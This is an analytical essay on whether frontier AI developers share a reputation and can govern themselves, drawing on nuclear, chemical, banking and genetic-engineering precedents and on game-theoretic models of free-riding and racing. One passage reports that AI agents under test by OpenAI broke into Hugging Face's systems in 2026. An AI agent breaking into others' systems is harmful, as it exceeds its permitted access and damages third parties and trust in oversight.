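Chen, Linke and Zumwalt (1983), in *An Event-Time Analysis of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident*, found almost no spillover to other utilities. They compared weekly returns for 60 weeks before and after the accident on 17 utilities that ran their own nuclear plants, 28 that had no nuclear plants, and General Public Utilities, which owned the damaged reactor. The owner's weekly returns fell short of what the market predicted by a total of 121.6% after a year (a running total can pass 100%). The other utilities' returns stayed about where the market predicted, with or without nuclear plants. *The Impact of "Three Mile Island" upon Electric Utilities' Cost of Capital* likewise treats the accident as one firm's problem. Chen, Linke and Zumwalt (1986) later acknowledged, in *More on the Impact of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident*, that their results conflicted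 with those of Bowen, Castanias and Daley (1983), in *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island*.

The negative finding is open to doubt. Chen and colleagues ran a second test that allowed for changes in how closely each share followed the market. Even the loss to the owner, General Public Utilities, was not statistically significant in that test, though the company had cut its dividend and told shareholders that it faced bankruptcy without government help. A test that can't detect that loss would probably miss a modest loss elsewhere. The test also measures average returns over the 60 weeks after the accident, so a sharp fall in the first few days would hardly register. Returns on the other utilities did become about twice as variable after the accident, while the whole market's became only slightly more variable. But this also happened to utilities without nuclear plants,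 so fear of nuclear accidents can't be the whole explanation.

The regulatory consequences are much less disputed. Bowen and colleagues list cancelled plants, tighter safety rules and delays in certifying finished reactors, which affected companies that had nothing to do with the accident. Barnett and King wrote in 2008 that regulators had not approved a new nuclear plant in the United States since the accident. Electric utilities' shareholders may have suffered less than nuclear power itself did because regulators set electricity prices partly to cover the utilities' costs, a protection AI developers would not have.

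Barnett and King found that accidents in the US chemical industry did more harm to other firms after a major crisis, and less after the industry set up a self-regulation programme. They suggest that a crisis changes how people interpret later events. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, minor lapses in airline security that nobody would have noticed before drew press attention and public demands for stricter rules.

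### The security incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. Anthropic, Meta and Google also made disclosures about the safety or security of their own systems that year. If developers share a reputation, these events could easily have damaged it.

The polls show little sign that the break-in lowered public opinion of AI, at least at first. People were about as gloomy about AI in September as they had been in March. Opinion was already poor before the summer, so it may have had little room to fall. People may also have paid little attention to the break-in because most of them had never heard of the company.

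Even a sharp fall in trust would have been hard to interpret. Several companies reported problems in the same year, so nobody could have separated the effect of OpenAI's incident from the effects of the others. Executives' public warnings about AI and candidates' campaigns against data centres could also have contributed. A good test of spillover would need one developer to fail while the others had no incidents for a few months, and polls that asked about each company by name before and after the failure. Quinnipiac's question about trust covered the leaders of AI companies as a group.

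Share prices don't help much either. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares that summer. Google and Meta did, but they earn most of their money from advertising, so the effect of a change in investors' view of their AI safety could easily be too hard to detect among everything else that moves the price.

A rival's failure could also help a firm known for safety, because a careful competitor is an obvious choice for customers leaving the failing company. But the failure may put some customers off the product altogether or bring new rules for everybody. Which effect is larger depends on whether outsiders can tell the careful firm from the careless one. Barnett and King mention that contaminated spinach reduced sales of all salad products, including those of companies with clean produce, presumably because shoppers could not quickly check which bags were safe.

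Anthropic was the company most likely to gain from OpenAI's trouble, because safety is a large part of its public image. But its sales growth slowed in the third quarter, when the Hugging Face incident took place, and thezvi thought a strong model from OpenAI was part of the reason. This is a weak test of whether safety attracts customers, since Anthropic had disclosures of its own to make, but it shows no sign that buyers abandoned OpenAI.

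If a careful firm gains when a rival fails, it has a strong private motive to be careful and to let people know. It might even monitor its competitors and publicise their lapses, but it would have less reason to warn them about a dangerous flaw or share a fix. Developers would then restrain themselves for competitive reasons, and the common interest that is supposed to make them restrain one another would be weaker.

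### Why a shared loss may not produce restraint

A made-up example illustrates the free-rider problem. Five firms can each spend 10 on a safety measure that protects 30 of value. Outsiders can't tell the firms apart, so all five share that value equally, whoever paid. A firm that spends gets back only 6 from its own measure and loses 4, whatever the others do, so none of them spends. If all five did, each would receive five shares of 6, or 30, and net 20.

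The outcome depends on how much of the benefit the spender keeps. A firm that kept more than a third of the 30 would get back more than its 10 and would spend without any agreement. This might be true of a company with most of the market, or one whose customers can see how careful it is.

Firms that deal with each other year after year can do better. Suppose that all five spend every year until somebody doesn't, and after that nobody ever spends again. A firm that skips its payment gets 24 from the other four's measures that year and nothing afterwards, while a firm that keeps paying nets 20 every year. Let δ be the weight that a firm puts on next year's payoff compared with this year's. Restraint pays if

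20 / (1 − δ) ≥ 24

which means that δ must be at least 1/6. Almost any company is that patient.

Now suppose that skipping the safety measure also lets a firm release its next model first, and that this lead is worth 100. The right-hand side becomes 124, and δ has to be about 0.84. The required δ also rises if the other firms are slow to notice, because the cheat then free-rides for an extra year before cooperation ends.

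| Illustrative case | Lowest weight on next year's payoff at which restraint pays |
|---|---|
| No lead to win, cheating ends cooperation after one year | 0.17 |
| No lead to win, cheating ends cooperation after two years | 0.41 |
| Lead worth 100, cheating ends cooperation after one year | 0.84 |
| Lead worth 100, cheating ends cooperation after two years | 0.86 |

A weight of 0.84 is equivalent to demanding a return of about 19% a year, and many companies would settle for less. But a company also has to consider whether there will be anything to cooperate over next year. Tirole's model accounts for this by multiplying a person's patience by the probability that the person will still be around. A company that discounts the future at 10% a year has a weight of about 0.91. If it also sees a 10% chance each year that one rival will pull ahead for good, its weight falls to about 0.82, which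 is too low for restraint to be worthwhile. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that if AI improves very quickly, responsible development may look more like a game that companies play only once, which gives them less reason to cooperate.

The punishment in this game is strange because if one firm cheats, the other four give up on safety too, which hurts the public at least as much as the original cheating. The punishment could also be triggered by mistake. Askell and colleagues note that companies may disagree about what an agreement requires, so there may be no clear line between keeping it and breaking it. They also note that some willingness to forgive can stop a misunderstanding from destroying cooperation. But forgiveness also reduces the penalty for cheating.

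People who share a resource don't always ruin it, however. Barnett and King describe how the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that managed their own fisheries, forests and groundwater, although influential theorists had expected every member to cheat. She found that such arrangements could work when people were able to negotiate rules, see whether others kept them and enforce them. In another of Barnett and King's examples, hotel owners at Niagara Falls agreed to limit development, which protected the view that brought their guests. A decision to cut two weeks of safety testing is easier to hide than a new hotel, so AI developers would struggle to see whether others kept the rules unless they let somebody inspect their internal work.

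The game may also be too gloomy about temptation, because it assumes that each firm's spending protects its own slice of value. In reality a single scandal might ruin everybody. Suppose that the five firms keep the full 150 between them only if all five spend, and lose all of it otherwise. A firm whose four rivals are spending then gains 30 by spending 10, so it has no wish to free-ride. What it has to fear is that somebody else will slip and make its own spending pointless. If it thinks that each of the other four has the same independent chance *p* of spending, it should spend when

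*p*⁴ × 30 > 10

or when *p* is above about 76%. With nine rivals in place of four, and the same 30 at stake for each firm, *p* would have to be above about 89%. Under these assumptions companies would want to be careful, but they would need a lot of confidence in every one of their competitors.

Askell and colleagues expect that confidence to be hardest to sustain when it is most needed. If two leading companies are close together, each has more to gain by cutting corners and so more reason to suspect the other of doing so. A company that thinks the risks are small creates a similar problem, since more cautious companies will expect it to press ahead. One company's mistrust then tends to increase the others'. They also ask why drug companies, which also profit from being first, don't race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability, industry rules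 and customers together make drug companies pay for a larger part of the harm they cause.

### Promises with penalties

Punishing only the firm that cheats would avoid the collapse of everyone's safety work. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies this kind of punishment in a model where two developers race for a large prize. A safe developer pays a cost at every step and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer pays nothing and moves faster, at speed *s*, but runs a risk *r* of a disaster that wipes out its winnings.

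In the main example, *s* is 1.5. If both developers cut corners, they progress 1.5 times as fast and keep their winnings with probability 1 − *r*, where *r* is the risk of disaster. When the prize is large enough to outweigh everything else, both do better cutting corners than being safe if 1.5 × (1 − *r*) is more than 1, that is, if *r* is below one third. When *r* is above about 78%, developers choose safety without outside intervention. Between those two figures, both would be better off safe, but competition pushes them to cut corners.

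Han and colleagues then let pairs of developers promise each other to be safe. A promise counts only if both developers make it, and a developer that breaks it loses speed. Either the other developer imposes this penalty, and slows itself down somewhat by doing so, or an outside institution does. The researchers simulated a population of 100 developers that tended to copy successful strategies.

Promises backed by penalties worked well in this setting. At the lower risk levels within the problem range, the most common developers were those that promised to be safe, kept their word and punished cheats. At higher risk levels, developers that stayed safe without promising anything took over. Some cheats survived when punishing a rival slowed the punisher about as much as the rival, so the result depends on an efficient penalty. An outside institution achieved much the same result as the developers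 did by themselves.

The model supports self-governance less than the paper's title might suggest. Han and colleagues propose enforcing the promises through legal contracts, which need courts to uphold them. Developers could choose whether to join, but those that did would be legally bound. The other penalty they mention is damage to a cheating developer's public reputation, which again depends on whether outsiders can tell who cheated.

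Developers that never promise anything go unpunished in the model. Han and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it leaves room for risky innovation where the danger is low. But "low" includes a one-in-three chance of disaster in their main example, because the payoffs include only the developers' gains and losses. If the payoffs also included harm to the public, safe development would be preferable in far more cases, and the freedom to stay outside the agreement might be a serious weakness.

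Han and colleagues compare the AI race with vaccine development. A vaccine maker can't profit from its product until the authorities approve it, so it has to show that it followed the safety procedures. The winner of an AI race can usually release its model and start earning without such approval.

Customers and journalists could supply part of the missing penalty by telling careful developers from careless ones. In the five-firm game, suppose that outsiders have a chance *q* of correctly identifying a firm that spends on safety. If they do, it keeps the whole 30. If they don't, it gets its usual 6. Spending is then worthwhile when

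30*q* + 6(1 − *q*) > 10

or when outsiders get it right more than one time in six. A fairly small amount of good reporting would solve the free-rider problem in this example, as long as people acted on it. It would do nothing about the race. A firm that could win a lead worth 100 by skipping the measure would skip it even if outsiders identified careful firms every time, because 30 is the most it could earn by being careful.

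### Developers outside the agreement

An agreement among today's leading developers would cover only some of the firms that share the industry's reputation. Suppose that in the original game the same five firms spend every year, but newcomers who spend nothing also benefit from that reputation. The five firms' measures still protect 150 of value, but more firms now share it. With ten firms in the industry, each receives 15, which is a net gain of 5 for the five spenders and 15 for the newcomers. With 15 firms, the spenders only break even.

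An agreement can survive a few free-riders, but its members have to accept that the free-riders do better than they do, which is harder when they are direct competitors. New companies also have less of a track record to protect and more to gain from a quick success. In Tirole's model, newcomers to an industry the public already distrusts gain little from honesty, so a bad reputation may attract companies that don't mind having one.

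Open-weight models raise a different problem, because once people have downloaded a model, the developer can't withdraw it or repair its safeguards on their machines. Anthropic could switch off its two models in June 2026, but a company that had released the weights could only stop distributing new copies. Other developers would therefore be exposed to a failure that the company responsible couldn't undo, even if it wanted to.

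Whether the failure of a Chinese open-weight model would hurt American companies' reputations depends on how people group AI developers. If the public sees "Chinese AI" as separate, such a failure might do little harm to OpenAI or Google and might even win them customers who want a supplier they know. If people don't distinguish Chinese AI from American AI, the American companies would suffer for conduct they couldn't influence. Evans and Guinnane's model suggests the damage should spread further if people think Chinese and American developers face similar costs and temptations.

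Foreign rivals can weaken restraint even if their accidents never reduce trust in American developers. A developer that delays a model for safety reasons loses ground to both foreign and domestic competitors. If the American companies could rely completely on one another but not on a Chinese company close behind, the lead worth 100 would still tempt them. Chinese developers answer to a different government, and American public opinion may matter little to a company that sells mostly elsewhere. American officials can block such a company's sales in the United States, but they can't use the threat of new American law to make it test a model more carefully before releasing it in China.

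### Antitrust law

Competition law limits what developers can do about a careless rival. Barnett and King note that in many industries antitrust law forbids a central industry body from controlling and punishing its members, so self-regulation has to depend on each company deciding to comply. That removes some of the most effective penalties in the theoretical models. Developers could hurt a developer that cheats by agreeing to deny it computing power, data or customers, but antitrust law exists to stop this kind of agreement among competitors. An agreement to delay new models could also look like a plan to limit supply and keep prices high.

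It is reasonable to suspect AI companies of collusion when they cooperate on safety. Askell and colleagues themselves use price wars as an example of a collective action problem that benefits the public while it lasts, though the companies would be better off if they all held back. From outside, a safety pact can look like a cartel, since the members of both promise one another not to do something profitable. Askell and colleagues answer that companies can agree on a minimum of safety work while competing on everything else. This distinction is clearest for agreements such as sharing research on how to test a model, and much less clear for a joint decision to hold back a product.

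A developer has more freedom when it acts alone. It can publish its own test results, criticise a rival's and, in most circumstances, refuse to do business with a company it considers reckless. Acting alone avoids much of the antitrust risk, but the developer bears the whole burden, including the risk of retaliation, while every other careful company shares the benefit.

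## Self-regulation in chemicals, nuclear power, banking and genetic engineering

Companies in other industries have organised to protect a shared reputation, despite free-riders and antitrust law. These efforts changed how firms behaved mainly where somebody could inspect each firm and penalise careless ones. The American chemical industry tried to regulate itself without inspections or penalties for about a decade, and the attempt seems to have done more to reassure people than to clean up the industry.

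### The chemical industry after Bhopal

On 3 December 1984 a toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Union Carbide's chairman, Warren Anderson, said this was an issue for the whole industry, not just his company. The claim suited Union Carbide, but its competitors came to agree. Barnett and King quote a vice president of Dow Chemical who recalled realising that a company with the best safety record in the world could still suffer from somebody else's accident. Insurers became reluctant to cover any business that handled chemicals, even where it posed no danger to the public.

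In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox cited polls in which favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, while unfavourable opinion rose from 40% to 58%. Only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies.

The chemical industry's trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989. Its members, about 180 firms that produced most of the industry's output, had to adopt the programme to stay in the association. The programme had ten principles and six codes, and the codes contained more than 100 management practices on matters such as pollution, plant safety and relations with neighbours. The codes specified what a company should set up but let it choose its own targets. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying an amount,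 and King and Lenox point out that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices.

Enforcement was just as loose. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the codes.

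Barnett and King tested whether Bhopal had made chemical firms more vulnerable to one another's accidents, and whether Responsible Care had made them less so. They searched newspapers for accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000. They excluded accidents that injured nobody, accidents that coincided with other company news, and Bhopal itself, because it was so extreme. For each of the remaining 92 accidents, they measured how far the five-day return on shares of other firms with chemical operations, 735 firms in all, fell short of the return predicted from the market's movements.

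Before Bhopal, an accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3% of their share value on average. The loss rose to about 1.1% between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, then became negligible. The firm that had the accident lost about 1% on average over the whole period. So in the late 1980s, a typical rival seems to have lost about the same percentage of its value as the firm that had the accident normally did. Since each such firm had many rivals, most of the total loss probably fell on firms that had no part in the accident.

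The fall in spillover after 1989 is better supported than the rise after 1984. Only about 4% of the observations date from before Bhopal, or roughly four accidents if each affected a similar number of firms. On the same assumption, about 16 accidents happened between Bhopal and the start of the programme, and more than 70 after it began. The shares of similar firms also tend to move together, so hundreds of share prices reacting to one accident aren't hundreds of independent pieces of evidence.

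The improvement was specific to accidents at members of the association. Before the programme, an accident at a member did about 0.8 percentage points more harm to other firms than an accident elsewhere, and this extra harm disappeared once the programme existed. Two other possible explanations are that investors were forgetting Bhopal and that outsiders were learning more about chemical plants, since companies began reporting their toxic releases to the EPA in 1987. Either would probably have reduced the harm from non-members' accidents too. Barnett and King also added the time since Bhopal to their model, and it explained little.

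Firms outside the association benefited as much as those inside it when a member's accident caused less alarm. Members account for only about 17% of the observations, so most of the firms in the study were free-riding, yet the programme survived. This is evidence against the most pessimistic version of the free-rider problem. Barnett and King aren't sure why members tolerated the free-riding. One suggestion is that large chemical companies used their buying power to make their suppliers comply, but the evidence for that is a few anecdotes.

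Joining doesn't seem to have made companies pollute less. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, summarises his and King's comparison of toxic emissions from members and non-members. A few large and relatively clean companies joined, but dirtier firms were generally more likely to. Members cut their emissions no faster than comparable non-members, and there was weak evidence that they cut them more slowly.

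Lenox explains this by treating membership as a kind of insurance. After an accident, a member could point to the codes as proof that it had followed accepted practice and had not been negligent. This protection was most useful to companies that polluted heavily. It also gave them less reason to spend money on cleaning up, and without inspections nobody in the programme was likely to expose them. The threat of expulsion wouldn't have helped much on its own, because a firm can avoid any penalty in a voluntary programme by leaving.

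The two sets of findings are compatible because one concerns investors' reactions to accidents and the other concerns pollution. Responsible Care required companies to tell their neighbours about a plant's risks and respond to their worries. Members gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions of dollars on advertising. After visiting an Exxon plant, one city manager said that he no longer had his earlier fears and that the company's openness mattered a great deal to him. People who already know what can go wrong at a plant learn less from an accident there, so they are less likely to take it as a sign of worse to come. Barnett and King think this outreach probably reduced the spillover, though they did not measure how much outreach each company did.

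Responsible Care may have prevented some accidents altogether, which neither study would have detected. King and Lenox measured emissions, and Barnett and King measured how investors reacted after an accident had injured someone. Even so, the industry calmed investors without any sign that its members were reducing pollution faster than other firms, which casts some doubt on the premise that trust depends on real safety.

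The chemical industry later made the programme stricter. In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), one defender answered the criticism by saying that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new mandatory security programme included third-party checks. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that the industry at first resisted his and Lenox's findings, but then changed the programme's leadership, brought in third-party verification of the standards and set up a system for disciplining and helping firms that fell short.

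King thinks these changes seem to have worked. He cites evidence that members became more likely to have environmental management systems that were reducing the toxic chemicals they generated. This is encouraging, but it would be stronger evidence if members' emissions had been shown to fall faster than those of similar firms outside the programme. King was also judging reforms that his own research had helped to bring about. Getting this far took about ten years. Without the emissions data that companies had to give the EPA, he and Lenox would have had little evidence for checking the members' own assessments.

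### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

American nuclear plant owners gave their own organisation, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), much more power over them. Accounts differ on who started it. Claims Journal (2010) says a panel President Carter set up after the Three Mile Island accident recommended creating it. According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, the utilities' chief executives incorporated INPO in 1979, before the panel released its final report. In both accounts, the owners acted while the government was deciding what to do about them.

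INPO sends teams to inspect every plant. A presentation published by CSIS, a think tank in Washington, describes how the system works. Companies help develop the standards, but INPO has the final say. It employs its own experienced staff, and other companies lend it people for the inspection teams. The teams look for excellence in safety, a higher standard than compliance with regulations. If a plant does badly, INPO can bypass its managers and take the matter to the company's board, and the pressure can lead to new executives or a shutdown. A plant's rating also affects its insurance costs.

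In INPO's first five years, some members challenged its authority. INPO gained more authority after a review by senior executives, who also demanded more accountability from the plants. The chemical companies did nothing similar until outside researchers embarrassed them.

INPO keeps its reports confidential. That probably makes plant staff more candid with the inspectors, but the public can't use the reports to decide which plants to trust. Boards and insurers respond to the ratings instead, and the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), has sometimes done so too. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice revealed an assessment to the NRC, which could then carry out its own inspection, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. INPO doesn't have to disclose assessments often for plant managers to take the possibility seriously.

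Insurance may have been as important as the regulator. The blogger Devanney, who has a low opinion of the NRC, stresses that no law or executive order created INPO. But he also argues that the owners' shared interest came partly from the Price-Anderson Act, a federal law on liability for nuclear accidents that in effect made them one another's insurers, and that a plant would find it almost impossible to get insurance without joining INPO. If he is right, the owners had little choice about joining, and they were protecting themselves against accident costs as well as damage to their reputations.

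In *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), the Project on Government Oversight accused the NRC of favouring the industry and found that some "high priority" safety issues had stayed open for nearly 20 years after Three Mile Island. Such a regulator may be a poor source of new rules, but it can still be useful to a body like INPO if it has the power to close a plant.

It is hard to say how much safer INPO made nuclear power. The United States hasn't had another accident like Three Mile Island, and Lenox counts nuclear power among the successes of self-regulation. But the government also tightened its safety rules after the accident, and INPO inspected every plant, so researchers have no uninspected American plants for comparison. The case for INPO rests on how its inspections work, which makes a benefit likely but doesn't show how large it was.

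Plant owners also had an easier task than AI developers because they hardly competed with each other. Most sold electricity in their own territory at prices that regulators set, so an owner that shut a reactor for repairs didn't lose customers to a less careful owner in another state. Oil companies are more like AI developers because they do compete. After the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, the White House commission on offshore drilling considered a body like INPO for the oil industry. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said any such body would add to strong federal regulation, not replace it, as Claims Journal reported.

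### The New York Clearing House

New York's banks provide the best evidence that competitors can police one another without a regulator's backing. Yue and Ingram's *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem* describes the New York Clearing House Association, which the city's commercial banks founded in 1853 to settle the cheques and notes they held against each other. The association gradually took responsibility for keeping its members financially sound.

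The banks had an unusually clear shared interest in keeping depositors' trust. Depositors couldn't easily judge the health of their own bank, so when one bank failed, they worried about the others and rushed to withdraw their money. A run could ruin even a sound bank in a few days, because the bank had to sell its assets quickly and at steep discounts to raise cash. Most reputational damage doesn't ruin a careful firm that quickly.

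At first the Clearing House dealt with panics by pooling its members' reserves. Pooling created a free-rider problem, since cautious banks got nothing for contributing and reckless ones could take bigger risks at the others' expense. From the 1870s the Clearing House used loan certificates instead. A member short of cash in a panic could borrow certificates and use them to settle its debts to other members, which left more cash for its depositors. The borrower paid the lending banks 6% to 10% interest, which gave banks with plenty of cash a reason to help and discouraged the others from borrowing more than they needed.

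The Clearing House also watched its members closely. They had to keep high reserves and report their condition every week, and it could audit a bank's books at any time, for instance after rumours about the bank. A new bank needed the approval of a majority of members to join. The Clearing House suspended or even expelled banks that refused to share the burden in a crisis, and an expelled bank lost both the clearing service and its access to help in the next panic. The Clearing House had only 50 to 60 members, all in one city, so the bankers knew each other and could value one another's assets.

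Yue and Ingram summarise a 2009 study they carried out with Luo, which found that membership of the Clearing House reduced a bank's rate of failure by 56%, after allowing for the possibility that different kinds of bank chose to join. Banks outside the Clearing House gained too. The failure rate for all of Manhattan's commercial banks was lower than before 1853 and no higher than under federal regulation after 1914. Comparisons across such long periods are rough, because much else about banking and the economy changed. But the figure for members is the strongest result in any of these industries, because it measures what the banks did and not only how outsiders felt about them.

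The system broke down because of firms outside it. At the end of the 1890s, trust companies, which had originally managed the money of the rich, began to compete with banks for deposits and loans. The Clearing House didn't admit them and refused to help when a panic hit them in 1907, and the crisis became much worse. This gave reformers who wanted public regulation of banking a strong argument, and in 1914 the Federal Reserve replaced the Clearing House as the regulator of commercial banks.

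The Clearing House also relied on the government's tolerance. By 1907 many of its certificates were circulating illegally as a substitute for currency, and populists accused it of usurping federal power. Yue and Ingram contrast the Clearing House with Responsible Care and conclude that self-regulation needs an "iron fist" to change how firms behave, but they accept that antitrust law is now an obstacle.

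### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

In the 1970s, biologists halted promising research, which the banks and the chemical companies never had to do. They had learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared that altered microbes might cause cancer or resist antibiotics. A group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published an open letter asking scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments until somebody had assessed the risks.

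Scientists seem to have observed the halt. In the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) quotes Berg's recollection that academic and industrial laboratories universally observed it. Berg organised the halt, so he isn't a neutral witness, but Vermeer also writes that scientists widely adhered to it. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California to decide what to do next. Most were scientists, including five from the Soviet Union, but lawyers, journalists and officials also came. They agreed that the research should continue under specific restrictions.

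*Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that self-policing was only a small part of what happened with Asilomar, which people often cite as proof that experts can govern themselves. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the Asilomar recommendations into official guidelines for the research it funded. On the evening of the announcement, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, held a hearing on whether the work should go ahead in his city.

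Cambridge then set up a review board, which met in public twice a week that autumn and questioned scientists from both universities. The city threatened a complete ban if the board couldn't agree on acceptable rules. Residents asked for measures beyond the federal guidelines, including a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections. The city council passed the rules in February 1977, and Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry. Several other university towns worked out their own rules. The scientists' self-restraint allowed time for public rules to be written, and these arrived within about two years of Asilomar.

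According to Vermeer, the pause worked because relatively few people did the research, they shared professional norms, they kept the discussion to technical questions of safety on which they could agree, and the pause was temporary. Later attempts to restrain human embryo editing had fewer of these advantages. More people had a stake in the subject, the commercial interests were larger, and much of the disagreement was about ethics. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had created the first genome-edited babies. Other researchers had known about his work and had not stopped him, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

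Early restraint in encryption research also weakened as commercial interest grew. Vermeer recounts that the US National Security Agency began talks with academics in 1979, and that they came to accept that the government had a legitimate reason to review some research on codes. Over the next two decades, banks, online shops and other businesses came to depend on encryption, and most of that agreement disappeared. The government then found it very hard to control encryption by law, because anyone could copy the software.

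AI faces commercial pressure more like that on embryo editing than that on the biology of 1975. Vermeer noted that both AI and embryo editing have large research budgets, huge expected benefits and international participation. He thought a moratorium on AI was unlikely to succeed unless people first agreed on which risks it was meant to address. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a call for a pause, and according to Vermeer even many of its signatories promptly ignored it. He allowed that an incident that made catastrophic risks obvious to the public might change this.

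### How frontier AI compares

| | Chemicals | Nuclear power | New York banks | Genetic engineering | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | About 180 members, with many firms outside | Every US plant owner | 50–60 members, with trusts outside | A small research community | Five main US developers, plus foreign and open-weight ones |
| Triggering crisis | Bhopal, 1984 | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Repeated bank panics | No accident, only feared hazards | Security incidents in 2026, but no mass-casualty disaster |
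| Inspection | Self-assessment, with third-party checks later | Regular visits by INPO staff and peers | Weekly reports and audits at any time | None during the pause; laboratory inspections later in Cambridge | External audits promised in the Joint Commitment |
| Power to punish | Almost none at first | Pressure through boards and insurance, or referral to the NRC | Suspension and expulsion | Peers' disapproval, then conditions on NIH funding | Very little over one another |
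| State backing | Environmental law and compulsory emissions data | Federal licensing and liability law | Little, until the Federal Reserve took over | Federal guidelines and city rules within about two years | Officials can restrict individual models |
| Outcome | Less spillover, but no faster fall in emissions at first | No accident on the same scale since, though tighter law also contributed | Fewer bank failures, until outsiders' troubles in 1907 | The pause held, and work resumed under rules | Too early to say |

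Frontier AI clearly shares one condition that helped self-regulation in other industries, a small number of firms. Five large developers should find it easier to watch each other than 50 banks did. A run of alarming incidents has also given them reason to cooperate, although no single event has frightened them the way Bhopal frightened chemical companies and Three Mile Island frightened nuclear operators.

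Developers have much less power over one another than the banks or the nuclear plants had. The Clearing House could take away something a bank needed, and a nuclear plant outside INPO would have struggled to get insurance. A developer that leaves a safety agreement keeps its customers, its computing power and its models. Insurance could eventually play the same part in AI, as Trout proposes, but only if developers couldn't operate without it. In the article for Tuck School of Business, King lists a direct way of punishing firms as the most important condition for an effective programme. He adds that successful programmes often rely on pressure groups or the threat of government action for this power.

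Governments back AI safety, but unpredictably. Nuclear plant owners knew that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close a plant over safety. AI developers also know that officials can block their models, but the officials' reasons may have little to do with how carefully developers tested them.

The race to be first is probably the largest difference between AI and the older cases. Banks competed hard, but a bank couldn't gain a permanent lead by keeping low reserves for six months. An AI developer may believe it could gain one by skipping safety work for that long. None of the older programmes shows how firms behave under that temptation. The biologists did give up a chance to be first, but they had far less money at stake.

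These cases also make self-regulation look easier than it is, because researchers mostly study it where it has arisen, and industries that did nothing after a scandal leave little to study. Yue and Ingram mention one failed attempt. In 1995 the discovery of a sweatshop at El Monte damaged the reputation of California's clothing companies, and some of them approached their main competitors about an alliance against sweatshops. The competitors suspected a ploy to gain an advantage, and the alliance never formed.

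## What AI developers have promised since 2023, and why

AI developers have formed alliances more easily than California's clothing companies did, at least on paper. Since 2023 the leading developers have signed five joint commitments and founded an industry body, and two of them have made matching pledges to admit outside evaluators. The promises have gradually moved from testing models towards auditing companies, but none sets a penalty for breaking it. Governments hosted four of the five signings, and the companies seem to have aimed their promises at officials at least as much as at the public.

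| Date | Promise | Companies | Main content | Means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments | Seven at first, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta | Test models, share information about risks, protect models from theft, label AI-generated media | None |
| July 2023 | Frontier Model Forum | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | Joint safety research and best practices | Conditions for membership |
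| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Sixteen, including xAI and one Chinese developer | Publish safety frameworks and hold back models whose risks are intolerable | Publicity |
| September 2026 | Evaluator pledges | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Admit embedded outside evaluators | Each company's own word |
| 29 September 2026 | Joint Commitment | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls, an internal team, an external auditor and a board committee | None announced, though deadlines followed |
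| 9 November 2026 | Paris Call | Ten, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft | Independent evaluations, warnings about incidents, ways to shut models down | None announced |
| 4 December 2026 | Dumfries House Principles | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, among others | Ten broad principles | Unclear |

### From the White House to Seoul

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises at the White House, and eight more companies joined them that September. According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the companies would attack their own models to find flaws and have outsiders do the same. They would share information about risks with one another and with governments, protect the weights of unreleased models, reward people who reported weaknesses, help users recognise AI-generated pictures and sound, and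 publish each major model's abilities and limits. They would also research harms to society and build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Outsiders could easily check some of these promises, such as publishing a report on a new model, but it is hard to see how a company could break a promise to "prioritize research". The promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than the company's best existing model. The companies intended the commitments to last only until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, so in 2023 they were at least describing self-governance as a stopgap.

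One of the eight promises was to set up or join a body to develop shared safety standards. Five days after the first signing, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, and Amazon and Meta joined it in 2024. Google's *Frontier Model Forum* says the Forum would support safety research, identify good practice and build a public library of tests. To join, a company had to develop frontier models and show a "strong commitment" to their safety. New York's Clearing House also chose its members, but a bank outside it lost access to help in a panic, whereas a developer outside the Forum loses very little. The Forum's founding announcement also didn't provide for inspecting or expelling members.

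In November 2023, 28 countries meeting at Bletchley Park in England agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", according to the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023). Their declaration led to a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies, including xAI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

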